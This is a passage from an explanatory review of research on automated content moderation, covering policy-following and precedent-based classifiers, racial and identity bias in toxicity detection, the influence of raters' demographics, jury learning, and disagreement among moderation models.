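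Another safety model, Shieldstral, accepts any policy, but it flagged 34% of the random posts. The researchers asked it about ten kinds of harm separately and flagged a post if any answer passed the threshold. If each question had a 4% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, this procedure would flag about a third of safe posts.

### Which rules the models cited

To see whether models that made the same decision relied on the same rules, the researchers asked them to explain their decisions on the moderated posts and quote the policy passages behind each decision. They divided the policy into 177 rules. Gemma never cited 50.3% of these, Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither cited 40.1%.

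Many of the rules concern matters such as phishing, copyright and ban evasion, and the researchers had left spam out of the sample. A moderator reviewing the same posts would rarely have needed those rules either, so the result does not show that the models overlooked half the policy.

Gemma and Qwen cited similar rules when they chose the same label, but less similar rules when they chose different labels. The rank correlation between their citation counts was 0.82 when the labels matched and 0.58 when they differed, where 1 means that both models put the rules in the same order of frequency. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models cite rules in identical proportions and grows as the proportions separate, was 0.08 when the labels matched and 0.36 when they differed. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

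Some of this pattern follows from the task. A model that has labelled a post rude will probably quote the definition of "rude", so models that choose the same label will tend to quote the same passage. Cases where the models interpret the same policy differently are more informative. For example, Gemma labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen cleared it and cited the allowance for provocative political opinion.

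Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision when the models disagreed, but their own agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). For posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. The analysis compares models with each other, and nobody asked Bluesky's moderators which rules they would have cited, so it cannot show whether the models match human judgement.

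### Precedents in addition to rules

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past cases help a model that already has the rules. They used Jev and Laya, two "System One" models, which read text as a language model does but return only a choice, a probability or a score. For each new post, the researchers retrieved the five most similar cases.

One of their benchmarks was PluRule, the collection of Reddit rule violations from Kachwala and colleagues. The other was *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which matched 7,704 examples to the 41 hate-speech rules that Facebook published in 2022. Graduate students found most of the examples in existing datasets, and GPT models wrote about a fifth. The answers therefore reflect the students' reading of Facebook's policy, not decisions by its moderators. The team also discarded any example that a checker thought did not match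 its rule, which removed many disputed cases.

The table gives the share of posts for which each model named the right rule or correctly answered that no rule was broken. The list of possible answers was the same with and without precedents.

| Benchmark | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% |
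| PluRule, test set | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| PluRule, test set | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. Laya barely changed on PluRule, and its scores there were well below the 50% that a model would get by always answering "no rule broken".

Jev may gain more in the six big communities because they have more precedents. These communities account for almost half of PluRule's violations, while the other 1,983 average between three and four each. A small community may have no past case that resembles a new one. Jev still gained about 11 points in the six communities when the researchers used a longer version of the prompt and drew precedents only from the training data.

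Kachwala and colleagues found that models recognise violations of common rules, such as civility, more easily than violations of local ones. With the full context, GPT-5.2 reached 69% on civility rules but only 44% on rules against reposts. An insult can be recognised from the comment alone, but recognising a repost requires information about what users have posted before.

Mazzoni and Failla also tested whether adding the text of the rules helped Jev when it already had precedents. Jev could choose only among the rules broken in the retrieved cases, or answer that none was broken. The text made almost no difference. Jev's score fell from 72.5% to 71.1% in the six communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the PluRule test set and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate. When the HateModerate precedents carried arbitrary codes instead of rule names, Jev scored 52.5%, so it could match a new post to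 old ones without knowing what any rule prohibited.

Those scores overstate what precedents can do alone. Given only precedents, Jev cleared 90% of the compliant comments in the PluRule test set but named the right rule for 26.5% of the violations. If none of the five cases had broken the relevant rule, Jev could not choose it. HateModerate may also favour precedents, because the students used keyword searches to find examples, so two examples of the same rule will often share words. For the rule against comparing people to filth, one student searched for "filth" and "dirt".

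### Better discrimination or more flagging

A model can catch more violations just by flagging more posts. To check for this, Mazzoni and Failla compared each model's ROC AUC, which measures how well its scores separate violations from acceptable posts, with the share of posts it flagged. They used two collections of offensive posts, OLID and HateXplain, and a version of ModerationBench in which captions replaced the images. The models had no written rules. Each pair of figures gives the result without precedents, then with five precedents.

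| Posts | Model | ROC AUC | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Jev | 0.789, 0.816 | 47%, 40% | 70%, 74% |
| OLID | Laya | 0.800, 0.702 | 34%, 74% | 75%, 53% |
| HateXplain | Jev | 0.749, 0.755 | 81%, 67% | 56%, 63% |
| HateXplain | Laya | 0.604, 0.515 | 61%, 97% | 56%, 43% |
| ModerationBench | Jev | 0.902, 0.940 | 25%, 32% | 84%, 87% |
| ModerationBench | Laya | 0.658, 0.723 | 41%, 77% | 62%, 51% |

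On OLID, precedents raised Laya's recall from 63% to 91%, but Laya also flagged twice as many posts and became worse at telling offensive posts from others. A platform that looked only at recall would have missed this decline. On HateXplain, Laya's F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.59 even though its ranking of posts had become almost random. About 42% of those posts were offensive, so flagging every one would also have given an F1 of 0.59.

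On ModerationBench, precedents improved Laya's ranking but pushed so many scores above the threshold that accuracy fell. A higher threshold could recover the lost accuracy. On the other two collections, precedents made the ranking worse, which changing the threshold would not fix.

Jev improved on all three collections, including ModerationBench, where similar examples had made the models in the original study flag too much. The difference may be that Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five nearest posts whether the researchers had judged them safe or unsafe, so Jev's examples could include acceptable posts that resembled the new one. Samory's work on Reddit approvals is consistent with this, since classifiers separated removals from approvals better after training on both. The retrieval may also have made the task easier than live moderation, because a quarter of ModerationBench comes from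 organisations whose posts are all safe, and the nearest neighbours of a university's announcement are likely to be other announcements.

### Training a model to follow any policy

Language models do not always apply the rules in their prompts. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. For example, the rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for esports chat banned only insults about gender. Each set allowed anything it did not ban. The models often failed to change their decisions when the rules changed, especially when the new rules were more permissive. They had apparently learned general ideas of harmful content that overrode the instructions. However, other language models supplied most of the reference labels, and people decided only where three models all disagreed.

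Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, their small policy-reading model, on examples that pair the same text with contradictory policies. The pairing is meant to keep the model from ignoring the policy. If ten policies forbid a comment and ten allow it, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than give that comment a score of 0.5. It has to use the policy's text to reduce its error further.

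The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then four versions of it ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some harms, the team also changed individual definitions, such as whether a hate-speech policy protected a particular group. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those harms.

Labelling every text by hand under every policy would have taken too long. The team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and a labelling tool based on GPT-4 applied both wordings to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed, and revised the policy until the labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This procedure finds ambiguous wording but misses errors the tool makes under both wordings.

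For the tests, the team set aside texts and policy variations that CoPE had not seen in training.

| Kind of content | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

CoPE has 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and runs on a single consumer graphics card. It matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it found only 17% of the violations, though all its flags were correct.

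Most of these tests used the team's own data, all in English. The policies also excluded anything that required judging an author's intent or whether a claim was true. Moderators often face such questions, and trolling, which depends on intent, was unusually common among the disputed Reddit cases. The scores therefore show that a small model can apply clear, unfamiliar policies, but not how it would handle a vague one. The F1 scores are also pooled over many policies, so they do not show how often CoPE changes its answer when one definition changes.

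### Models fitted only to past decisions

When a rule changes, adding new decisions to a conventional classifier's training data may not be enough. Suppose moderators used to remove 90% of a certain kind of post, and a new rule cuts this to 10%. The existing classifier will keep scoring these posts at about 0.9. If engineers retrain it on 9,000 old decisions and 1,000 new ones, the score that best fits the data is (8,100 + 100) / 10,000 = 0.82, high enough for removal at most thresholds. They have to discard or relabel the old decisions, or give the new ones more weight.

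A new prohibition is harder still, because the log may contain no examples of it. Facebook's hate-speech policy bans advertisements for services that claim to change people's sexual orientation, but Zheng and colleagues' annotators found only three matching examples in existing datasets. The team also tested four widely used detectors not trained on Facebook's written rules. All four handled severe violations better than milder ones, such as stereotyping, and all except OpenAI's often flagged acceptable posts. Adding examples matched to the policy improved one popular detector without much loss on its original test, but it took 28 annotators to collect and check the examples for 41 rules.

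Past decisions can still be useful after a policy changes if the model learns them together with the text of the rules, as Samory and colleagues' models did.

A model prompted with a library of precedents could have the opposite problem if its prompt combines a new policy with old decisions. None of these benchmarks tested that conflict. But Jev's scores hardly changed when it received the rules as well as the precedents, so a platform that updates its rules can't assume that the model will disregard cases decided under the old ones.

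## Differences across groups of speakers and raters

A model can match human decisions on most posts and still serve one group of users badly. It may remove harmless posts by or about that group more often than other harmless posts, which a tester can discover by counting errors against the reference labels. It may also reproduce labels that mostly reflect the views of people outside the group, which an error count will not reveal because it treats those labels as correct.

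### Comments that name a group

Toxic comments often name the people they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed three variants of ROC AUC to detect this. ROC AUC measures how well a model's scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

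- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model cannot tell toxic comments about the group from harmless ones.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that do not mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high and are likely to become false positives.
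- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that do not mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value means that toxic comments about the group score too low and are likely to become false negatives.

Suppose a forum tests a classifier on 1,000 comments.

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, group not named | 880 | 0.1 |
| Toxic, group not named | 90 | 0.7 |
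| Harmless, group named | 20 | 0.8 |
| Toxic, group named | 10 | 0.9 |

There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one. The classifier ranks only 90 × 20 = 1,800 of these pairs in the wrong order, those in which the harmless comment names the group and the toxic one does not, so its overall ROC AUC is 0.98. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, but BPSN AUC is 0. No threshold removes all the toxic comments and keeps the harmless ones that name the group. At a threshold of 0.65, the forum removes every toxic comment but also all 20 harmless comments that name the group. At 0.85, it keeps those 20 but misses 90 of the 100 toxic comments.

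An early version of Jigsaw's Perspective classifier had a milder form of this fault. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, tested it on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 but BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing. Jigsaw added harmless training comments containing identity terms, and BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version. On real comments, results improved mainly for short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most examples. They did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom it had added none.

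The three measures don't detect smaller shifts in the scores. For "black", BPSN AUC was 0.99 in the early version and 1.0 in the later one. But another of Borkan and colleagues' measures implies that a harmless sentence with this word outscored a harmless background sentence about 76% of the time in the early version and 82% in the later one. The shift was too small to push harmless sentences above toxic ones in this test, where every sentence was either clearly harmless or clearly toxic.

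All of these measures require reliable labels. If raters had marked the forum's 20 harmless comments as toxic, the same scores would have produced an overall ROC AUC of 1, and the tester could not have calculated a BPSN AUC because no comments about the group would have been labelled harmless.

### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets more likely to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not used by all of them, were more often labelled offensive or abusive in widely used collections of tweets. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In another of about 100,000, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive". Perspective showed a similar pattern, giving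 "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). This was possible because raters had labelled nearly all the African American English tweets in the test set offensive. Because the classifier got 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets wrong but only 5.7% of all the tweets in African American English, at most about 12% of them can have had any other label.

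Researchers had collected the tweets using a list of terms associated with hate speech, which probably contributed to the racial difference. But the classifiers also treated racial groups differently on tweets collected without such a list. Among people who reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive as tweets by White people. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

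The raters' labels also depended on what they knew about the speaker. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets. Three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were White. In 42.5% of the ratings of African American English tweets, workers said that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

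### Commercial moderation services

Many sites buy moderation services instead of training their own classifiers. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with over five million queries between March and August 2024. The suppliers disclosed little about the underlying models, and the reference labels came from public research datasets, so the audit does not measure agreement with any platform's moderators.

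The table shows results for two of the four collections. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse, while ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements that are often hateful without using slurs. Half the items in each test were hateful or toxic.

| Service | Civil Comments, harmless but flagged | Civil Comments, toxic but missed | ToxiGen, harmless but flagged | ToxiGen, hateful but missed |
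|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure is doubtful. On an evenly split test, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% would mean that OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful statements. Perspective's last figure partly reflects the threshold. Its ROC AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also produced some more false positives.

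The services made more errors about some groups than others. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective were all worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when the comments were about LGBTQ people. All the services often missed implied hatred, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech.

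These error rates could partly reflect mistakes in the labels, or some groups having harder examples than others. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also used a test that needs no labels. They took sentences containing a word for a minority group, replaced that word with its majority counterpart, and compared the scores of the two versions. In sentences that were not hateful, the minority word usually produced the higher score. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay", on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. Words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than words for White people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

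The two tests gave different results for Google's service. It wrongly flagged much harmless content about Muslims, but replacing "Muslim" and similar terms had little effect on its scores. Other words common in such comments may have caused the false positives, and a test that changes only the identity term cannot detect this.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 apparent errors. They judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the false positives were hateful and 7% to 12% of the misses were not. Label mistakes therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most. These rates describe the services as of 2024, and the suppliers may have changed their models since.

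### Bias from the labels and bias from the model

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bias that enters when researchers collect posts from bias that enters when people label them. Either kind can lead a classifier to associate harmless words with toxicity.

A classifier can be biased even if all its training labels are correct. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues examined, 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If a classifier recognised the topic but nothing else about these comments, its most accurate score for each would be 0.28. Harmless comments on the topic would then score higher than most other comments, because the classifier could not distinguish them from toxic ones as the raters had.

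A tester can check whether a model adds to its raters' bias by comparing the model's decisions with human labels on comments kept out of its training. The false positives that Sap and colleagues found are evidence of added bias, because the classifier called those tweets offensive and the raters had not. The better evidence of the raters' own bias is that they gave fewer "offensive" ratings when they learned about the dialect. A classifier can therefore copy its raters' bias and also add to it.

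The word-swap test shows that a model responds to an identity term, but not where it learned to. A tester could find out by giving the two versions of each sentence to different raters from the same pool. If the raters' labels change as much as the model's scores, the model may be reproducing their bias. If the labels stay the same, the bias comes from the collection or the model.

If a model wrongly flags harmless comments about a group because its training data contained too few of them, adding correctly labelled examples helps. This helps much less if raters also label those comments toxic. The developer then needs different instructions or different raters. A change in labelling can also make a model stricter without affecting one group more than another. For example, descriptive labels raised violations by similar amounts for comments mentioning men and women.

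### How raters' identities affect their judgements

Different raters would produce different labels, though not necessarily better ones. The largest public evidence comes from a 2021 survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each worker rated 20 comments, and each comment received five ratings. The researchers used Perspective scores to choose the comments and favoured the score ranges in which people disagreed most.

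With other characteristics held constant, the odds that a rater would call a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. They were 22% lower for people who had seen such content aimed at others, and 13% higher for members of racial or ethnic minorities. Differences between men, women and non-binary people were not significant.

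Raters within the same demographic group differ considerably. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted an existing classifier's threshold for each rater, accuracy improved by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they adjusted it for each demographic group.

Chen and Lee used the same survey to study removal. They excluded people with missing details, as well as non-binary respondents, who were too few for the analysis. This left 16,221 raters, who gave 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments. For each comment, raters had said that it should be allowed, that it should be removed, or that the decision depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed", which made up 15.4% of the answers, as a demand for removal.

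To compare groups fairly, Chen and Lee examined how different people judged the same comment. This method leaves out comments on which everyone agreed, so the estimated probabilities are higher than 15.4%. Women wanted a comment removed with a probability of 0.33 and men with a probability of 0.30. The figures were 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 0.31 for others. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents all wanted more removals than White respondents, with probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. It is uncertain whether Asian or Black respondents wanted more removals, because the regression behind these figures shows a stronger effect for Black respondents.

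### Simulated moderators

Chen and Lee then simulated how the make-up of a moderation team would affect different users. In each run, they drew 20 survey respondents as moderators, in chosen demographic proportions. For each comment that any of the 20 had rated, they used the recorded answer of one of those raters, picked at random, as the decision. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each composition.

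They measured a group's protection by how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the comments, as rated by that group:

protection = (average before − average after) / average before.

If women rate the toxicity of four comments as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5. Removing the comment rated 3 lowers the average to 1, a protection of 33%. Removing the comment rated 1 raises it to 1.67, which leaves women with a more toxic forum. The measure therefore depends on which comments the moderators remove, as well as how many.

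Users were generally better protected when more of the moderators belonged to their own group. As the share of men among moderators rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users were less protected than others until about 40% of the moderators were LGB, while about 6% of the US population is LGB. Mostly Black teams gave Black users nearly 30% protection, but almost every other team protected Black users less than users of any other racial group.

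Chen and Lee also matched the simulated teams to real populations. With moderators who resembled the US population, protection was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With teams matched to Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Black and LGB users were less protected even when the team resembled the US population. Across all four populations that Chen and Lee tried, protection was 10.6% to 13.5% for Black users and 9.3% to 11.4% for LGB users, compared with 14% to 18% for users who were not LGB.

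The low figures for Black and LGB users may partly reflect how these respondents used the rating scale. They rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than White and non-LGB respondents did, on a scale from 0 to 4 where the overall average was about 1. Suppose removals lower one group's average from 1.00 to 0.85, a protection of 15%. If a second group rates every comment 0.3 points higher, the same removals lower its average from 1.30 to 1.15, a protection of 11.5%. Chen and Lee could still be right that moderators from other groups leave up the comments Black and LGB users find most toxic, but the percentages alone do not establish it.

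A moderator's own rating also counts towards her group's average. If she finds a comment very toxic and removes it, her group appears well protected, even if its other members would have disagreed. This matters most for small groups. About 93% of the comments that Hispanic respondents rated had only one Hispanic rater. Hispanic users' protection fell from 26.6% with a representative team to about 15% with the Reddit-matched one. In a supplementary simulation that covered all the comments and estimated the missing decisions, their protection fell by only 4 points.

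The respondents were crowd workers who gave their own opinions of isolated comments rather than enforcing a platform's rules, and the team decisions were simulated. Training and a detailed policy might narrow the differences between groups. The simulation is still relevant to classifiers that learn from crowd workers' labels.

### Predicting the decisions of absent raters

Chen and Lee also simulated panels of up to 20 moderators who voted on each comment. Because only about five people had rated each comment, they trained a model to predict how the other raters would have answered. The model used the comment's text and Perspective scores, the rater's demographic details, and a set of numbers learned from that rater's other answers. When a rater had actually answered, they used that answer instead.

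The model had a ROC AUC of 0.84 on judgements kept out of its training, compared with 0.74 for a model that saw only the text and 0.66 for the Perspective scores. Chen and Lee consider this close to the limit set by human disagreement, since Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was only 0.14. But they do not calculate such a limit, and a low alpha does not imply one for a model that has information about who is judging. The model also reproduced each group's overall removal rate to within about one percentage point.

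On the most toxic comments, the predicted differences between groups were only about half as large as the observed ones, although by both measures the model appeared to have captured the groups' views. This error can be hard to see in an overall removal rate. Suppose women want 60% of the most toxic comments and 10% of the rest removed, while men want 40% and 10% removed. If the most toxic comments make up a tenth of the total, the overall rates are 15% for women and 13% for men. A model that predicts 55% for women and 45% for men on the most toxic comments, and 10% for both on the rest, will have overall rates of 14.5% and 13.5%. Both are within half a point of the true rates, even though the model has reduced the difference on the most toxic comments from 20 points to 10.

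Chen and Lee tried six other designs, and none recovered the lost differences. They attribute this to a lack of information, because their models could not predict how toxic an absent rater would find a comment more closely than to within about 0.6 points. They then adjusted the predictions so that each group's removal rate at a given level of toxicity matched the recorded answers, which recovered 69% to 81% of the observed differences on the most toxic comments. With the adjusted predictions and a majority vote of five moderators, LGB users were less protected than others until about 70% of moderators were LGB.

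The model may not have erased as much real disagreement as these figures suggest. Chen and Lee identified a group's most toxic comments from that group's own ratings, which often came from a single person. Suppose two groups have identical views, and the comments are chosen because one member of the first group found them extremely toxic. That person will probably want them removed, while a random member of the second group will be less likely to. The recorded answers will then show a difference between the groups that does not exist, and a model that predicts both groups correctly will seem to have erased it. A better test would use some members' ratings to select the comments and other members' answers to measure removal. The survey has enough women, men and White respondents for this, but only 0.8% of its comments have two Hispanic raters.

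### Choosing a jury

If raters disagree, a developer can decide openly whose judgements a classifier should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for doing this, using the same survey. Its model predicts how each rater would score a new comment by combining a language model that processes the comment with a recommender system that models the rater.

The developer specifies the composition of a jury, for example 12 people, by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws 100 juries with that composition, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. The developer can also see how often juries with the same composition would have decided differently, or change the composition to suit the topic, so that more women judge comments about women.

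The jury learning model's predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A conventional classifier, which gives one score per comment, was off by 0.90. A version of the model given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. This fits the results of Kumar and colleagues' threshold adjustments. The conventional classifier was less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

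Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the survey's mix of raters. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the conventional classifier's decisions on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which raters were more divided.

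Some decisions would have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters, because the jury model was also more accurate than the conventional classifier. When both predicted the average score of the people who had actually rated a comment, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the classifier's was 0.41. Comparing two juries in the same system would isolate the effect of jury composition. The study also did not test whether the moderators' communities preferred the new decisions.

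The average errors for each group also do not show whether the model preserves differences between groups on the most toxic comments. Chen and Lee based their prediction model on jury learning, so it could lose these differences too. If it did, adding seats for a group would change the verdict less than adding real members of that group would.

The main objection is that someone still has to choose the jury. A platform could leave out the people a comment attacks or select jurors who share its preferences, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that every classifier already has a jury, usually one that nobody chose deliberately, which in this survey was 74% White. Making the choice explicit at least lets users dispute it, and they recommend that platforms publish the jury's composition and let anyone test alternatives.

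A platform that publishes its jury's composition still has to decide what that composition should be. In Chen and Lee's simulations, teams that mirrored the population protected Black and LGB users least, so mirroring the population may be less neutral than it seems. If the platform gave those groups more seats, it would have to justify giving their members more influence per person than other users have. It would also need to collect sensitive details about its raters. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform might use the jury to avoid taking a position on its rules or to deflect blame for its decisions, and argue that it should remain accountable for both.

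## Comparisons between models: consistency and uncertainty

Once a platform has decided whose judgements its model should follow, it also needs the model to apply them consistently. Testers can check this without reference labels by comparing models. If two models disagree about whether to remove a post, only one can match the moderator's decision, so two models that disagree on 8% of posts must have error rates that average at least 4%.

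Consistency can mean that a model gives the same answer when it is given the same post again or reworded instructions. It can also mean that models trained on the same labels to the same accuracy agree on individual posts, or that products from different companies agree with each other. A model can repeat its own answers almost perfectly and still disagree with an equally accurate model.

### The same model asked again

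In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and specialised safety models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. The items range from online comments to chatbot prompts. Changing the random seed hardly affected the general-purpose models' error rates (standard deviation at most 1.2 percentage points), because these models always gave their most probable answer.

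A model's answers vary more when it samples them at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this on a related task, whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded to each of 876 requests 20 times, under different seeds and degrees of randomness, and its decision changed at least once on 32% of the requests. Replacing the separate language model that classified the replies lowered the figure to 27.3%, so some of the instability came from the classification. A platform can avoid most of this variation by turning random sampling off.

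Changes in the wording of instructions are harder to avoid. Hu reworded the instructions for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model kept its tendency either to flag too much or to miss too much. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the tendency in four of the 12, although the letters were unrelated to the content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two newer models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of a random sample of Bluesky posts as their instructions became more detailed. These rates are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe.

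Instructions can also make a model's decisions vary with an assigned ideology. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave the same model different ideological personas and compared the resulting decisions. For Llama 3.1 70B on one collection of posts, Cohen's kappa was 0.77 between personas with the same ideology and 0.70 between personas with different ones. On another collection, the values were 0.56 and 0.39.

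A model can change its answer without being at fault. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that models' hate speech decisions flipped when the same text carried markers of the speaker's ethnicity, though less often with larger models. But crowd workers in the experiment by Sap and colleagues were also less likely to rate a tweet "offensive" when told it was in African American English, so a model that never changed its answer would not have matched their judgements.

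### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

Two models that each get 10 of 100 posts wrong can disagree on as many as 20. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models perform equally well on average but classify individual posts differently.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how consistent toxicity classifiers are when their training is repeated. They took the most accurate of the popular classifiers on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and repeated its training 40 times on the same dataset, ToxiGen. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose training error was at most 1.016 times that of the public classifier. They did the same with a second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comment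 data, and kept 16 of 20 versions.

Gomez and colleagues measure disagreement between models in two ways. Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two of the models disagree. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that give different answers to a post, averaged over the posts. If five of 35 models remove a post and 30 keep it, 5 × 30 = 150 of the 595 pairs disagree, or 25%. That post adds as much to arbitrariness as one on which the models split evenly.

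| Models | Arbitrariness | Average pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 35 trained on ToxiGen | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| 16 trained on Jigsaw data | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues overstate the 34% arbitrariness when they compare it to a judge deciding a third of all cases by tossing a coin. A fair coin would make about half the pairs of models disagree on each of those posts, but only about a quarter did, which corresponds to roughly five dissenting models out of 35. Arbitrariness also grows with the number of models. If every model had a 1% chance of departing from the usual answer to each post, 35 models would produce an arbitrariness of 30% even though only 2% of pairs disagreed. Pairwise disagreement is more useful to someone whose post is removed, because it measures how often retraining with another seed would change the decision, which is on about one post in 12.

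The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because researchers built several of the test collections to be difficult. The public ToxiGen classifier was right on 83% of ToxiGen's own test items but only 58% to 68% of the items in the other three collections. The retrained versions agreed with each other on about 92% of items in DynaHate, the hardest collection, so they must have shared most of their mistakes there.

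Human disagreement explains only part of the disagreement between models. The models disagreed more on sentences that had divided the human annotators, although they had not been trained on how the annotators split. But they also disagreed on sentences that the annotators had judged unanimously. Arbitrariness also varied by topic. Among the ToxiGen-trained models, it was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and 30% for speech attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw-trained models, it was more than twice as high for racist speech as for speech attacking women or men.

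A majority vote among several versions makes decisions more repeatable. If each version has a 14% chance of giving the less common answer to a post, a vote of five gives that answer about 2% of the time. However, the vote cannot correct a mistake that most versions share.

### Models from different developers

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of classifiers on real comments. A noise audit measures how much competent decision-makers vary on the same cases, without establishing who is right. The researchers ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments, a million each from news videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Agreement among the classifiers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers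 and 0.03% by all nine. About 17.5% were flagged by exactly one, so a site using any of the other eight would have left each of those comments up.

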